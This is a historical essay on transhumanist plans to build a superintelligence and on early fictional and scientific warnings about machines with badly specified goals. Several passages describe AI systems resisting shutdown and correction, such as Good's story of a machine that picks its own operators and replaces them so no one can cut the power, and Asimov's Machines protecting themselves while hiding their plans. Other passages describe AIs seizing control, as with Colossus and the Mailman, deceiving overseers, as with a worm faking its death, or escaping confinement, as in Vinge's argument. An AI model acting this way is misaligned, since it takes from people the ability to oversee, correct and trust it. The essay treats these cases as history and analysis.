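# Transhumanist plans to build a superintelligent mind, and the fear of badly specified software

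## The terms, the people and the main dates

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the present limits of human lifespan, ability and intelligence. From the 1980s on, some transhumanists argued for building a mind far more capable than any human being. Novelists, mathematicians and engineers had already warned that a powerful machine with the wrong goal could wreck human life simply by doing what its makers had told it to do. By the early 2000s, some people both hoped to build such a mind and feared that it might be given the wrong goal, and their work became one source of the research now called AI safety.

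### The word and the movement

The standard definition comes from the Transhumanist FAQ, which the philosopher Bostrom (2003) wrote up for the World Transhumanist Association with the help of many contributors. It defines transhumanism as a movement whose members think it possible and desirable to improve the human condition fundamentally through applied reason, especially by developing technologies that would end ageing and greatly enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities, and by making them widely available. Transhumanism is also the study of the potential benefits and dangers of these technologies, and of the ethics of using them. The FAQ acknowledges that "even the survival of our species could be at risk".

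The word "transhumanism" is older than the movement, and most accounts credit it to Julian Huxley, the British evolutionary biologist and first head of UNESCO, though many get the date wrong. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, went through Huxley's papers and found the word in a private note of 11 February 1951 that named T. S. Eliot as his inspiration. Huxley used it in public that April, in two lectures in Washington, and reached a wider audience with a 1957 essay. *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) also gives 1951 as the correct year. The date of 1927, which still circulates, probably comes from a book he published that year and reissued in 1957. The French engineer Jean Coutrot had already used the word in 1937, for an ideology that would unite the various humanisms, and the Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall had used it in 1940. Nobody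 has shown that Huxley took it from either of them.

Huxley's idea of transhumanism differed from that of many later transhumanists. In his *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted in 2015), humanity has become the "managing director" of evolution without choosing the role, and has to explore its own possibilities. He proposed to do this through education, better towns, a population policy and techniques of spiritual development, and did not include thinking machines. He also wanted "man remaining man", whereas many later transhumanists hoped to become posthuman, with capacities so far beyond ours that the word "human" would no longer clearly fit. Dunér mentions Huxley's advocacy of eugenics as one explanation for why later transhumanists kept their distance from him. She thinks their lack of interest in the past may matter as much, because they saw themselves as the future.

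The movement took shape in the United States. In the 1960s Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher, proposed cryonics, which means freezing people who have just died in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, a Belgian-born Iranian American who taught at the New School in New York, renamed himself FM-2030. He used "transhuman" to mean a person in transition to the posthuman. His 1989 book, *Are You a Transhuman?*, listed the signs of such a person, including prostheses, plastic surgery, constant travel and a rejection of traditional family values. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, observes that nobody ever explained why cosmetic surgery and frequent air travel should bring a person closer to posthumanity.

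Max More gave these scattered enthusiasts a shared doctrine and an organisation. He was born Max O'Connor in Britain and moved to California for a doctorate in philosophy. He launched the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Morrow in 1988, published an essay in 1990 that set out a philosophy under the name transhumanism, and founded the Extropy Institute with Morrow in 1992. "Extropy" was a play on entropy. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. His followers, the Extropians, leaned libertarian, and their early principles included "spontaneous order", which More later replaced with "open society". The institute held conferences, but Bostrom suspects that its email list mattered more. Many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s, and the best of the discussion was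 well ahead of anything in print.

In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More claims that he coined "transhumanism" independently and that Huxley's use came to light only years later. The second claim is hard to reconcile with More's own magazine. Dunér found that a glossary More compiled for the issue after his 1990 essay credited "transhuman" to Julian Huxley and "transhumanism" to More himself. Three issues later, Huxley's name was gone. More may still have coined "transhumanism" independently.

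In early 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. They wanted an organisation that was open to transhumanists of all political views, more academically respectable, and free of the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier gatherings. By Bostrom's count it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries by 2005. The association shared people with the Extropy Institute from the beginning. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, posted the outline of the association's founding document to the Extropians' email list that July and asked for answers. A later edition of the association's *Transhumanist FAQ* thanks More, Pearce, the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American who would soon write about "Friendly AI", his term for a superintelligence designed to be reliably good for people.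 The Extropy Institute went on until 2006, so an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology cannot be right that the association emerged from its dissolution.

### Superintelligence, the routes to it, and the singularity

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. In an August post to the Extropians' list, Bostrom (1998) wrote that such a mind would have to outdo the best human brains in fields including general wisdom, scientific creativity and social skills. He left open what it would run on and whether it would be conscious.

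Transhumanists discussed three routes to a superintelligent mind. Artificial intelligence means writing or training software that thinks, without modelling it on a particular human brain. Brain emulation, which transhumanists usually call uploading, would copy an existing brain. Bostrom describes scanning a brain in sufficient detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it to automatic microscopes, then reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan, combining this with computational models of each type of neuron, and running the result on a powerful computer. If this worked, the person's memory and personality would continue as software, and could then be sped up or improved. Enhancement would raise the powers of a living brain through genetic engineering, drugs or electronic interfaces.

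The choice of route matters to the fear of superintelligence as much as to the hope for it, because it determines where the new mind's aims come from. An enhanced or uploaded person would start with human motives, good or bad, though the enhancement or copying might damage them. An artificial intelligence would start with whatever aims its makers managed to give it.

The singularity is the predicted point at which minds greater than human make the future impossible to foresee. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress so rapid that human affairs "as we know them, could not continue". There the word meant any great break. The narrower sense, in which machines that improve themselves cause the break, goes back to the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. The novelist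 and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularized this sense in 1993 with a forecast that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. A few people set out to bring the singularity about, and by 2000 they called themselves Singularitarians.

The transhumanists who planned to build a superintelligent mind were a minority. Bostrom reports that some transhumanists thought the singularity likely while others expected no sudden change from artificial intelligence, and he insists that transhumanism does not depend on the singularity. He describes its agenda as making enhancement safely available to everyone. Max More lists artificial intelligence among many relevant technologies, including regenerative medicine and neuroscience, and he later ran Alcor, a cryonics organisation. Humanity+'s *The Transhumanist Manifesto* dwells on longevity and the eradication of disease.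 The seminars that *Extropy* advertised in 1996 had titles such as "Living to 120+" and "Being Transhuman".

These are statements by organisers, and nobody counted what the members wanted. The anthropological entry instead places the computational mind at the centre of transhumanism, and it borrows a distinction between a "carbon-based" kind, concerned with bodies, and a "silicon-based" kind, concerned with superintelligence. The distinction is useful, but the entry's account of the centre fits uploaders and the more cosmic writers better than it fits a movement whose own definition begins with ageing. Building a superior mind was one of the movement's aims from early on, and a few transhumanists made it their life's work. Even in an introductory text, *What Is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom put superintelligent machines among the possibilities of a future "ranging from unlimited bliss to the extinction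 of intelligent life".

### Four ways in which software does harm

The fear needs definitions as much as the hope does, because ordinary speech runs together four quite different things.

A coding error is a fault that stops a program from doing what its specification says. For example, a phone alarm is meant to follow the local clock, but a coding error makes it ring an hour late on the morning the clocks change.

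A program with a misspecified goal follows its specification exactly, but the specification omits or distorts what the program's makers wanted. For example, a navigation app that ranks routes only by the minutes they save will send lorries down a lane past a primary school if that route is fastest, even if its code has no bugs.

A system can also learn the wrong goal in training. Most current AI systems learn through training instead of following hand-written rules. Training adjusts them until their answers fit the examples or earn a good score, and more than one rule may fit. Suppose an office trains a spam filter on its old mail, with every message labeled correctly, and all the messages in Portuguese happen to be spam. The filter may learn to throw out anything in Portuguese, and nobody will notice the mistake until a customer writes in that language.

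Deliberate misuse doesn't require a fault in the software. For example, a fraudster uses a voice-cloning program to imitate a grandson in trouble, and the grandmother sends money.

People who warn of a "poorly programmed" superintelligence may mean a coding error, a misspecified goal or a wrongly learned one, and often they do not say which. The remedies have little in common. Testing a program against its specification will catch coding errors, but a program with a misspecified goal will pass the test. A wrongly learned goal is harder to correct because it is spread over a great many numbers set by training, with no line of code to fix, and a better statement of the goal would not by itself have prevented it. The relevant evidence differs too, so a payment system that crashes is almost no evidence about the central fear in this history, which concerns machines that work. Some cases fit more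 than one category. A programmer who types a minus for a plus in the formula that scores a system has made a coding error and has also given the system the opposite of the intended goal.

### Dates

- 1863: Samuel Butler, later a novelist, publishes "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper and suggests that machines will succeed humans as the dominant form of life.
- 1951: Julian Huxley uses the word "transhumanism" in public for the first time.
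- 1960: The mathematician Norbert Wiener warns that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.
- 1965: I. J. Good describes the intelligence explosion.
- 1988: Max More and Tom Morrow bring out the first issue of *Extropy*.
- 1993: Vernor Vinge presents his paper on the technological singularity.
- 1998: Nick Bostrom and David Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association.
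- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, today the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brings the argument about badly chosen goals to a general public.
- 2023: The British government holds the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and sets up an AI Safety Institute.
- 2026: Researchers under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publish the second International AI Safety Report, a review that governments commissioned.

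### Kinds of evidence

The evidence for how these events are connected varies widely in kind and strength. A dated text proves that an idea was in print by a certain day, but not that anybody acted on it. Butler's letter could have gone unread for a century and would look the same to us now. First-person accounts supply motives that texts leave out, but bad memory and self-interest can distort them; More's story of how he came by his word, compared with his own glossary, is a small example. Theory can establish that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for any real machine. Experiments can help test those assumptions, although they show only what particular systems did under conditions that somebody chose, often to provoke the fault. Records of incidents describe software in actual use and harm to real people, but people report incidents unevenly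 and rarely record how often the same software did no harm. A survey with a fair sample can measure what researchers or the public believe today, but not what the subscribers to an email list believed in 1996.

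## Warnings in fiction and science, 1863 to 1984

Fear of thinking machines is more than a century older than organised transhumanism. In some stories the machines rebel against people or replace them, and in others they ruin people's lives by doing what they were built to do. These two fears should be kept separate, though writers often confuse them, because the obvious remedy for rebellion is to make machines obedient, and obedience causes the harm in the second kind of story.

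### Machines that rebel or take over

In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler, who was running a sheep station in New Zealand, sent "Darwin among the Machines" to a Christchurch newspaper. He described machines as a new kind of life that evolves in human hands, far faster than animals do. People were creating their own successors, he wrote, and in the course of ages would find themselves "the inferior race". Butler's machines become dominant without attacking anyone, because people keep improving them and depend on them more and more. He expected them to keep people in fair comfort, as people keep horses and dogs. His remedy was to destroy every machine at once. It is hard to tell how far he was joking. Two years later, in the same newspaper, he argued almost the opposite, that machines are extra limbs and raise the people who own them. He used both arguments in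 his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), which became much better known than the letter. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey of science fiction from Ithaca College, traces the idea of machines turning on their makers only as far back as the novel.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. His robots are artificial people made of living tissue, and a factory sells them as cheap workers. They rise up and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. They revolt because a scientist at the factory has altered some of them at the request of the heroine, who hoped to give them something like a soul. They begin to want what people want, including power over others. The danger comes from the robots becoming more like humans, so better-worded instructions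 would not have prevented the revolt.

### Machines that do as they are told

E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) partly anticipates the fear of badly specified software. Its people live underground, each alone in a small room, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation at the touch of a button. They seldom meet, and think it odd to want to. Over the generations they forget how to live without the Machine and how to mend it, and when it breaks down they die. Long before then, they have become feeble and incurious while the Machine still works and gives them what they ask for. The final disaster, however, is a mechanical failure, and not the result of a badly worded goal.

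In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), no machine malfunctions. The hero, Underhill, sells household robots in a small town. He finds a new shop run by sleek black machines that call themselves humanoids and offer their services free. They all follow one rule, the Prime Directive: "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". Soon they are doing the town's police work and banking, and Underhill is out of business.

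The trouble starts with how the humanoids interpret "harm". The directive doesn't specify how much danger is acceptable, or mention that people might choose to take a risk, so the humanoids treat every danger as harm, and before long they treat unhappiness as harm too. The directive also doesn't specify what to do when an order conflicts with somebody's safety. The humanoids always choose safety, so "obey" means very little.

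People may no longer drive or use sharp tools, and doors open only for the humanoids. The humanoids take romantic novels away from Underhill's wife because the characters are unhappy. On planets they have ruled longer, they have shut the laboratories because science can produce weapons, and scholarship has died out because they can answer any question. They prevent suicide. People may still play cards or walk in the park while a humanoid watches.

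The humanoids perform brain surgery on people who resist. Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, invented them. An earlier discovery of his had led to a war that destroyed his planet, and he wanted servants that nobody could ever turn into weapons. He therefore built their central brain so that no human, including himself, could tamper with it, and when he saw what the directive was doing he could not change it. He and Underhill build a device to destroy the brain from a distance, but it fails. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes up cheerful and with no memory of what he fought against. Underhill, who has seen what happens to unhappy people, assures the humanoid at his side that he is happy too.

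The fault in the story lies in the humanoids' rule, which names one thing their maker wanted, safety, and leaves out nearly everything else he would have wished to keep. Every humanoid works perfectly, with no coding error, and nobody misuses them. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, files the story under "perverse instantiation", Bostrom's later term for carrying out the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its point. The label fits, but Williamson was not forecasting the future of computers. He later said that he had written under the shadow of the atomic bomb, about inventions made with the best intentions, and he also traced the story to an over-protected childhood.

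Isaac Asimov worked from almost the same rule but let his readers decide whether the result was bad. In his earlier stories, robots obey a First Law that forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great computers called the Machines plan the world's economy under that law, but small errors have begun to appear, such as a surplus of steel and a canal that is behind schedule. The head of the world government suspects sabotage by a society that dislikes the Machines and ignores their instructions. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, works out that the Machines foresaw this and arranged the errors themselves. With each error, a member of the society loses his position and suffers no more harm than that requires. The Machines have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole. They have concluded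 that humanity needs them, so they protect themselves first, and they tell nobody what future they are planning. The head of government finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful because it will end war.

Later commentators have tended to group these stories as tales of rebellion. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a survey of the subject for *Fortune*, put the sorcerer's apprentice next to Frankenstein's monster, although the apprentice's broom only fetches water, as the boy told it to. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023), an academic history of work on extinction risk from AI, lists Asimov's laws with *Frankenstein* and Butler as echoes of an old fear that our creations will turn against us. Asimov's Machines never turn against anyone in that sense, but follow their law more thoroughly than the people who wrote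 it had imagined.

### Turing, Good and the off switch

The scientists who took up the subject around 1950 first asked who would be in charge. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, said in a 1951 talk that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He thought people should therefore expect machines to take control at some stage, in the way Butler had described in *Erewhon*. He did not discuss what goals the machines would have.

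I. J. Good had worked with Turing on German naval codes during the war. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) supposed that someone builds a good enough machine for, say, $100 million, and uses it to design a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over every problem in science and technology, and the result would be either a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters. Good thought the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings", which was also the aim of the machines in a story Williamson had published twelve years earlier.

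This was six years before the paper that Burden and colleagues credit with the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good suspected that no artificial brain would be much use until it came close to the critical size, so people would pass very quickly from having no good machines to having many superb ones. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989.

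Good (1965) expressed both hope and fear in his famous paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, meaning one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. This would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at 100,000 million pounds or more to the world, so Good proposed valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times that, but warned that "the sign is uncertain". The machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant. He expected it to be a vast artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment much as a child does, which is closer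 to present AI systems than Williamson's single sentence of instructions. But the paper is mostly about memory, meaning and the brain, and he did not explain how to make the machine docile.

Five years later, Good (1970) returned to the question of control in *Some future social repercussions of computers*. He called for an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Some people had told him that it would be enough to stand ready to cut the power. Good replied with a story in which people have come to trust the machine's advice. It recommends who should operate it, and that they be paid well. It picks older men, who will not worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots, so no person is left to cut the power. Meanwhile it has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and,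 if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the "motivation" of the machines, as they should with politicians.

The machine in this story succeeds because an off switch depends on the people who control it, and a clever adviser can choose those people. It breaks no locks and, until the end, hurts nobody. Good assumed that the machine would want to stay on but did not explain why, a gap later theorists tried to fill. He was also less sure of the remedy than his remark about motivation suggests. In 1982 he pointed out that philosophers had failed to settle the basic questions of ethics in 2,500 years, and he would not rule out building the machine first and asking it for the answers.

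### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He gave the clearest early warning by a scientist about machines with the wrong purpose, as distinct from machines with the wrong master. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began by attacking the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Wiener pointed to IBM's checkers (draughts) programs, which scored possible moves by features such as the number and mobility of the pieces, and revised the weight of each feature by going over past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the man who had programmed it.

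Wiener inferred that the designer of a learning machine loses track of how it reaches its conclusions, and that the machine may act too quickly for anyone to catch up. People could in theory always criticise what a machine does, but the criticism might come long after it could make a difference. He compared the human controller to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no information about the position of his limbs. Similarly, a person with a working off switch may not learn in time that he should use it.

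He illustrated the danger with a factory and a war. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, he may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In the military example, a machine that decides when to launch missiles cannot learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. It has to learn from war games, which need rules for deciding who has won. If those rules do not match what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything else, including national survival. In present terms, this is a misspecified goal in a trained system. Neither example requires the machine to be superintelligent or malicious.

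Wiener drew the general principle from tales of magic, in which genies and talismans grant wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener concluded that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once they have started it, they should be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

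Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel* reprints passages in which he insists that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out only what people have put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He says that any intentions it seems to have are ones the programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones it derives from those by rules the programmer wrote.

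Samuel's argument is an excellent reply to Čapek but hardly applies to Wiener's bottle factory. Wiener compared machines to genies because genies grant exactly what people ask for, and he had not said that machines have wills. A machine that carries out only the intentions specified in advance will also carry out a mistaken specification. The two men did disagree about originality. Samuel could fairly say that he had put in the rule by which his program learned, and so, indirectly, everything it learned. But he could not have predicted its moves from that rule, or it would not have beaten him, and Wiener was worried about people who cannot predict what a machine will do. Samuel also passed over the possibility that a programmer may approve of a goal but not of all the "subsidiary intentions" that serve it.

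Samuel did not change his mind. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the subject as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) was still arguing with Wiener seventeen years after Wiener's death, in comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani. He accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged his fears "largely unjustified". Two decades without a catastrophe were evidence against any prediction of early disaster, but weaker evidence against a warning that applied only to machines people could not stop in time. In the same draft, Samuel also endorsed Wiener's 1952 statement that machines threaten us only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", a description that fits a badly specified goal rather well.

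### From Colossus to Minsky's genie

By the 1960s governments were buying computers for air defence, which gave novelists a plausible setting for a machine that nobody can switch off. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that no enemy can tamper with it. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart and demands a communication line to it. When the two governments cut the line, the machines fire missiles until the governments restore it, and together they take over the world to keep the peace. Colossus seizes power in the course of doing the job it was built for, so its rebellion is hard to separate from obedience. The same year, C. Maxwell Cade argued that a nation that limits what such a machine may know will get poor advice, while a nation that sets no limits will have surrendered its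 government to the machine. Yet any nation that refuses to build one, Cade argued, risks domination by a nation that does.

James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) opens with a smaller accident that is closer to Wiener's warnings. Engineers on the Moon ask a computer network to clear away a ridge as soon as possible. The network bombards the ridge with loads from a launcher that normally ships ore, nearly killing the people working there.

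Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay would popularise the singularity, finished his novella *True Names* in January 1980. Its hackers are fighting an unknown power called the Mailman, who is taking over the world's computer networks, and they wonder whether he is human or an alien. He turns out to be a forgotten program that a National Security Agency team had written some ten years earlier to protect large computer systems. The team had designed it to grow in power and awareness regardless of its operators' policies or mistakes. Managers cancelled the project, but somebody left a copy running. The Mailman was seizing the network to protect it from everyone, including its owners. The hacker Erythrina says at the end that he was "only doing what he had been designed to do". Erythrina is an old woman who has had one stroke and expects another. She has adapted the Mailman's code to hold her own personality,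 and is gradually moving into the network so that she will outlive her body. The plot thus combines a runaway program with the transhumanist hope of uploading.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, wrote an afterword for the 1984 edition. Most of it is about how people use symbols to cope with things they do not understand. In a passage that Longterm Wiki reproduces, he wrote that the "ultimate risk" comes when "greedy, lazy, masterminds" design programs that pursue goals and also make themselves ever more powerful. He thought people would be tempted to do this partly to avoid working out what they want, just as someone offered three wishes by a genie might well begin by asking what to wish for. He warned that the slightest careless mistake in designing such powerful machines could lead them to put their own goals ahead of ours. He cited Williamson's humanoids,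 Colossus, the computer HAL from *2001* and the Mailman.

Minsky writes that the Mailman "evolves new ambitions of its own", but Vinge's character reports that the program was doing its job. Even Minsky, a founder of the field writing in the same volume as the story, described the program as having rebelled. Muehlhauser dates the writing of the afterword to 1983. The version Minsky put online, *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (Minsky, 1984), is dated 1 October 1984, and Minsky notes there that he had considerably revised it, so only the printed book is safe evidence for his wording at the time.

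People also credit Minsky with an example in which someone asks a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, and the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware for the task, killing everyone. It has the same form as Bostrom's more famous machine that makes paperclips. The attribution is weakly supported. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, in slightly different words, and cites no text of his. The earliest known printed source is one it does cite, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, published in 2001. Minsky may well have used the example in a talk or in conversation. But until somebody finds it in a dated text of his, it is evidence of what people were writing in 2001, and the genie is the evidence for his warning of the early 1980s.

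### Who had read whom

All these texts predate the transhumanist plans to build a superintelligence, and hardly any of their authors belonged to a transhumanist circle. The dates alone do not show that the transhumanists learned the fear from these texts. A few authors named predecessors. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, and Minsky cited Williamson and Jones. Good complained that hardly anyone outside science fiction discussed the control of ultraintelligent machines, and thought science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates the discussion's move from fiction to science to 1950, but ideas continued to pass between the two for decades.

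Links from these warnings to later thinkers are harder to find. Burden and colleagues write that the speculations of the twentieth century had a "profound influence" on later thinkers. Vinge's 1993 essay supports this claim well, since it draws heavily on Good's intelligence explosion. But the idea it carried forward was runaway improvement, which is separate from Wiener's point about purposes. Several people could also have reached Wiener's point independently, since stories about genies contain most of it.

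Muehlhauser's timeline, the source for many later accounts, should be read with this in mind. He was running the Singularity Institute when he compiled it, and he was looking for the first appearance of ideas that his colleagues already held. He applied newer terms to old stories. For example, he listed a 1977 novel about a computer worm that fakes its own death as an early case of the "treacherous turn", a phrase from a book that Bostrom had not yet published. He wrote that the ideas grew and mutated as they "passed from mind to mind", but a list of dates cannot show that one person got an idea from another. In the comments he gave a more cautious reason for doing such history: he wanted to learn how often people reach these conclusions on their own.

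One commenter objected that Muehlhauser was making a "cherry picked set" and leaving out the sceptics, whom the commenter considered the great majority of qualified people. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea before 1993. The commenter answered that nobody bothers to refute a notion until it becomes popular, and that people who disagree simply say something else. Both overlooked published evidence of such criticism. Good reported in 1965 that B. V. Bowden had told British television viewers there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Samuel's refutation of Wiener's article appeared in *Science* in 1960. The timeline includes neither Samuel's piece nor Wiener's.

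## Why some transhumanists set out to build a superintelligent mind

In 1965 I. J. Good wrote that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, but he never tried to build one. A few transhumanists did plan to, and they gave five main reasons in manifestos and on the Extropians' email list. They expected a superior mind to solve problems that people cannot, including death, and to protect people from other dangerous technologies. They argued that somebody would build it anyway, so well-meaning people should build it first. They also thought that minds greater than ours would be valuable in themselves, even if they replaced us, and that people could keep up with machines by merging with them.

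### From a forecast to a project

Vernor Vinge wrote about a coming "singularity" in a 1983 article for *Omni* magazine, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction gives as the earliest known use of the word in this sense. Ten years later, in *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four ways it might happen: computers might wake up, large networks might wake up together with their users, links between people and computers might become so close that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He quoted Good on the last invention but complained that Good had not faced the consequences, since such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He was not campaigning for it, and wrote that he would be more comfortable if it were a thousand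 years away instead of twenty.

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out to make the forecast come true. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the list that he had grown up hoping to live as an upload, build his own planet and explore the galaxy. Then he borrowed a collection of Vinge's stories from a library and read, on page 47, that the world would "pass beyond our understanding" once people created intelligences greater than their own. He thought that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he wrote an essay, "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996) announced it in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* on 18 November, when he was seventeen. The essay's "Interim Meaning of Life" was to get to the singularity as fast as possible.

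The word for such people, "Singularitarian", changed its meaning. Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined it in 1991 for someone who believed that a singularity would come. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, redefined it as someone who thinks creating a greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to create one. According to a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, he had asked Plus for ownership of the word and got it. Not everyone adopted this definition. More (2001) had still not added the word to his lexicon of Extropian terms at the end of 2001, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used it for anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. So a person who used the label did not necessarily want to build a superintelligent mind.

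The list archives are good evidence of motives, because they contain dated messages that people wrote to one another at the time, without knowing how things would turn out. They can also be used to check later recollections. In 1998, for example, Yudkowsky recalled having been sure two years earlier that superhuman minds would be ethical, and he insisted on exactly that in a message of December 1996. But the surviving copies cover the years before 1998 only in part, and people dispute how complete they are, so the absence of an objection proves little. The archives also overrepresent people who posted often. The manifestos are harder to date, because Yudkowsky kept revising them. The surviving versions of the *Principles* and of his "Plan to Singularity" date from April 2001, and the *Principles* mentions Friendly AI, an idea he developed after the first version, so not all of it is evidence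 of what he thought in January 2000.

### Solving what people cannot

The reason Yudkowsky felt most strongly was the hope of ending death and suffering. In the *Principles*, he pointed out that 150,000 people die every day. He wanted to end death, poverty, cruelty, illiteracy, old age and stupidity permanently. He reasoned that people solve problems with intelligence and that technology could produce far more of it, so helping to create a superior mind would do more good than working on any single problem. Gordon Worley, who edited a guide for newcomers, explained in *Singularitarian FAQ* that Singularitarians therefore worked only on technologies that led to the singularity, and left other advances until afterwards, when they would come quickly or no longer matter.

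All this assumes that the superior mind would want to help. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) thought he could show that it would. He started from the fact that most goals serve other goals. A man crosses the room to get a tissue, and he wants the tissue to stop an itch. If he keeps asking why, he ends up with goals that evolution or his upbringing gave him and that nobody has ever justified. Yudkowsky thought a much cleverer mind would routinely question such goals and look for one that needs no further justification. That goal would be the same for every mind, just as a first cause of the universe would be the same for everybody. If the mind could not find it, it would make finding it an interim goal. He concluded that the "Powers", a word he borrowed from Vinge's fiction for minds far above ours, would be ethical.

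At most this shows that a clever mind would look for a goal that justifies itself. It does not show that such a goal exists, that it would have anything to do with human welfare, or that the mind would give up its original goals on finding it. Yudkowsky noticed the last gap, because he made his conclusion depend on whether the new goal could override "built-in goals". But he took this as a reason to leave out fixed rules such as Asimov's laws of robotics, which he thought could badly backfire. His argument for trusting the machine therefore led him to oppose restraining it. Another member of the list had asked why the meaning of life should be the same for everybody. To that member, the meaning of a chicken's life was to be their food.

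In September 1998 Yudkowsky was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for their atoms. A few years later he stopped assuming they would be ethical.

### Coming anyway

Vinge made the best case that nobody could stop the singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also did not think people could lock up a superhuman mind and use its answers safely, as Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had suggested. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner would have a year to think for every half-minute his captors experienced. Vinge also doubted that builders could protect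 themselves by putting rules into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able than its rivals, and competition would favour them.

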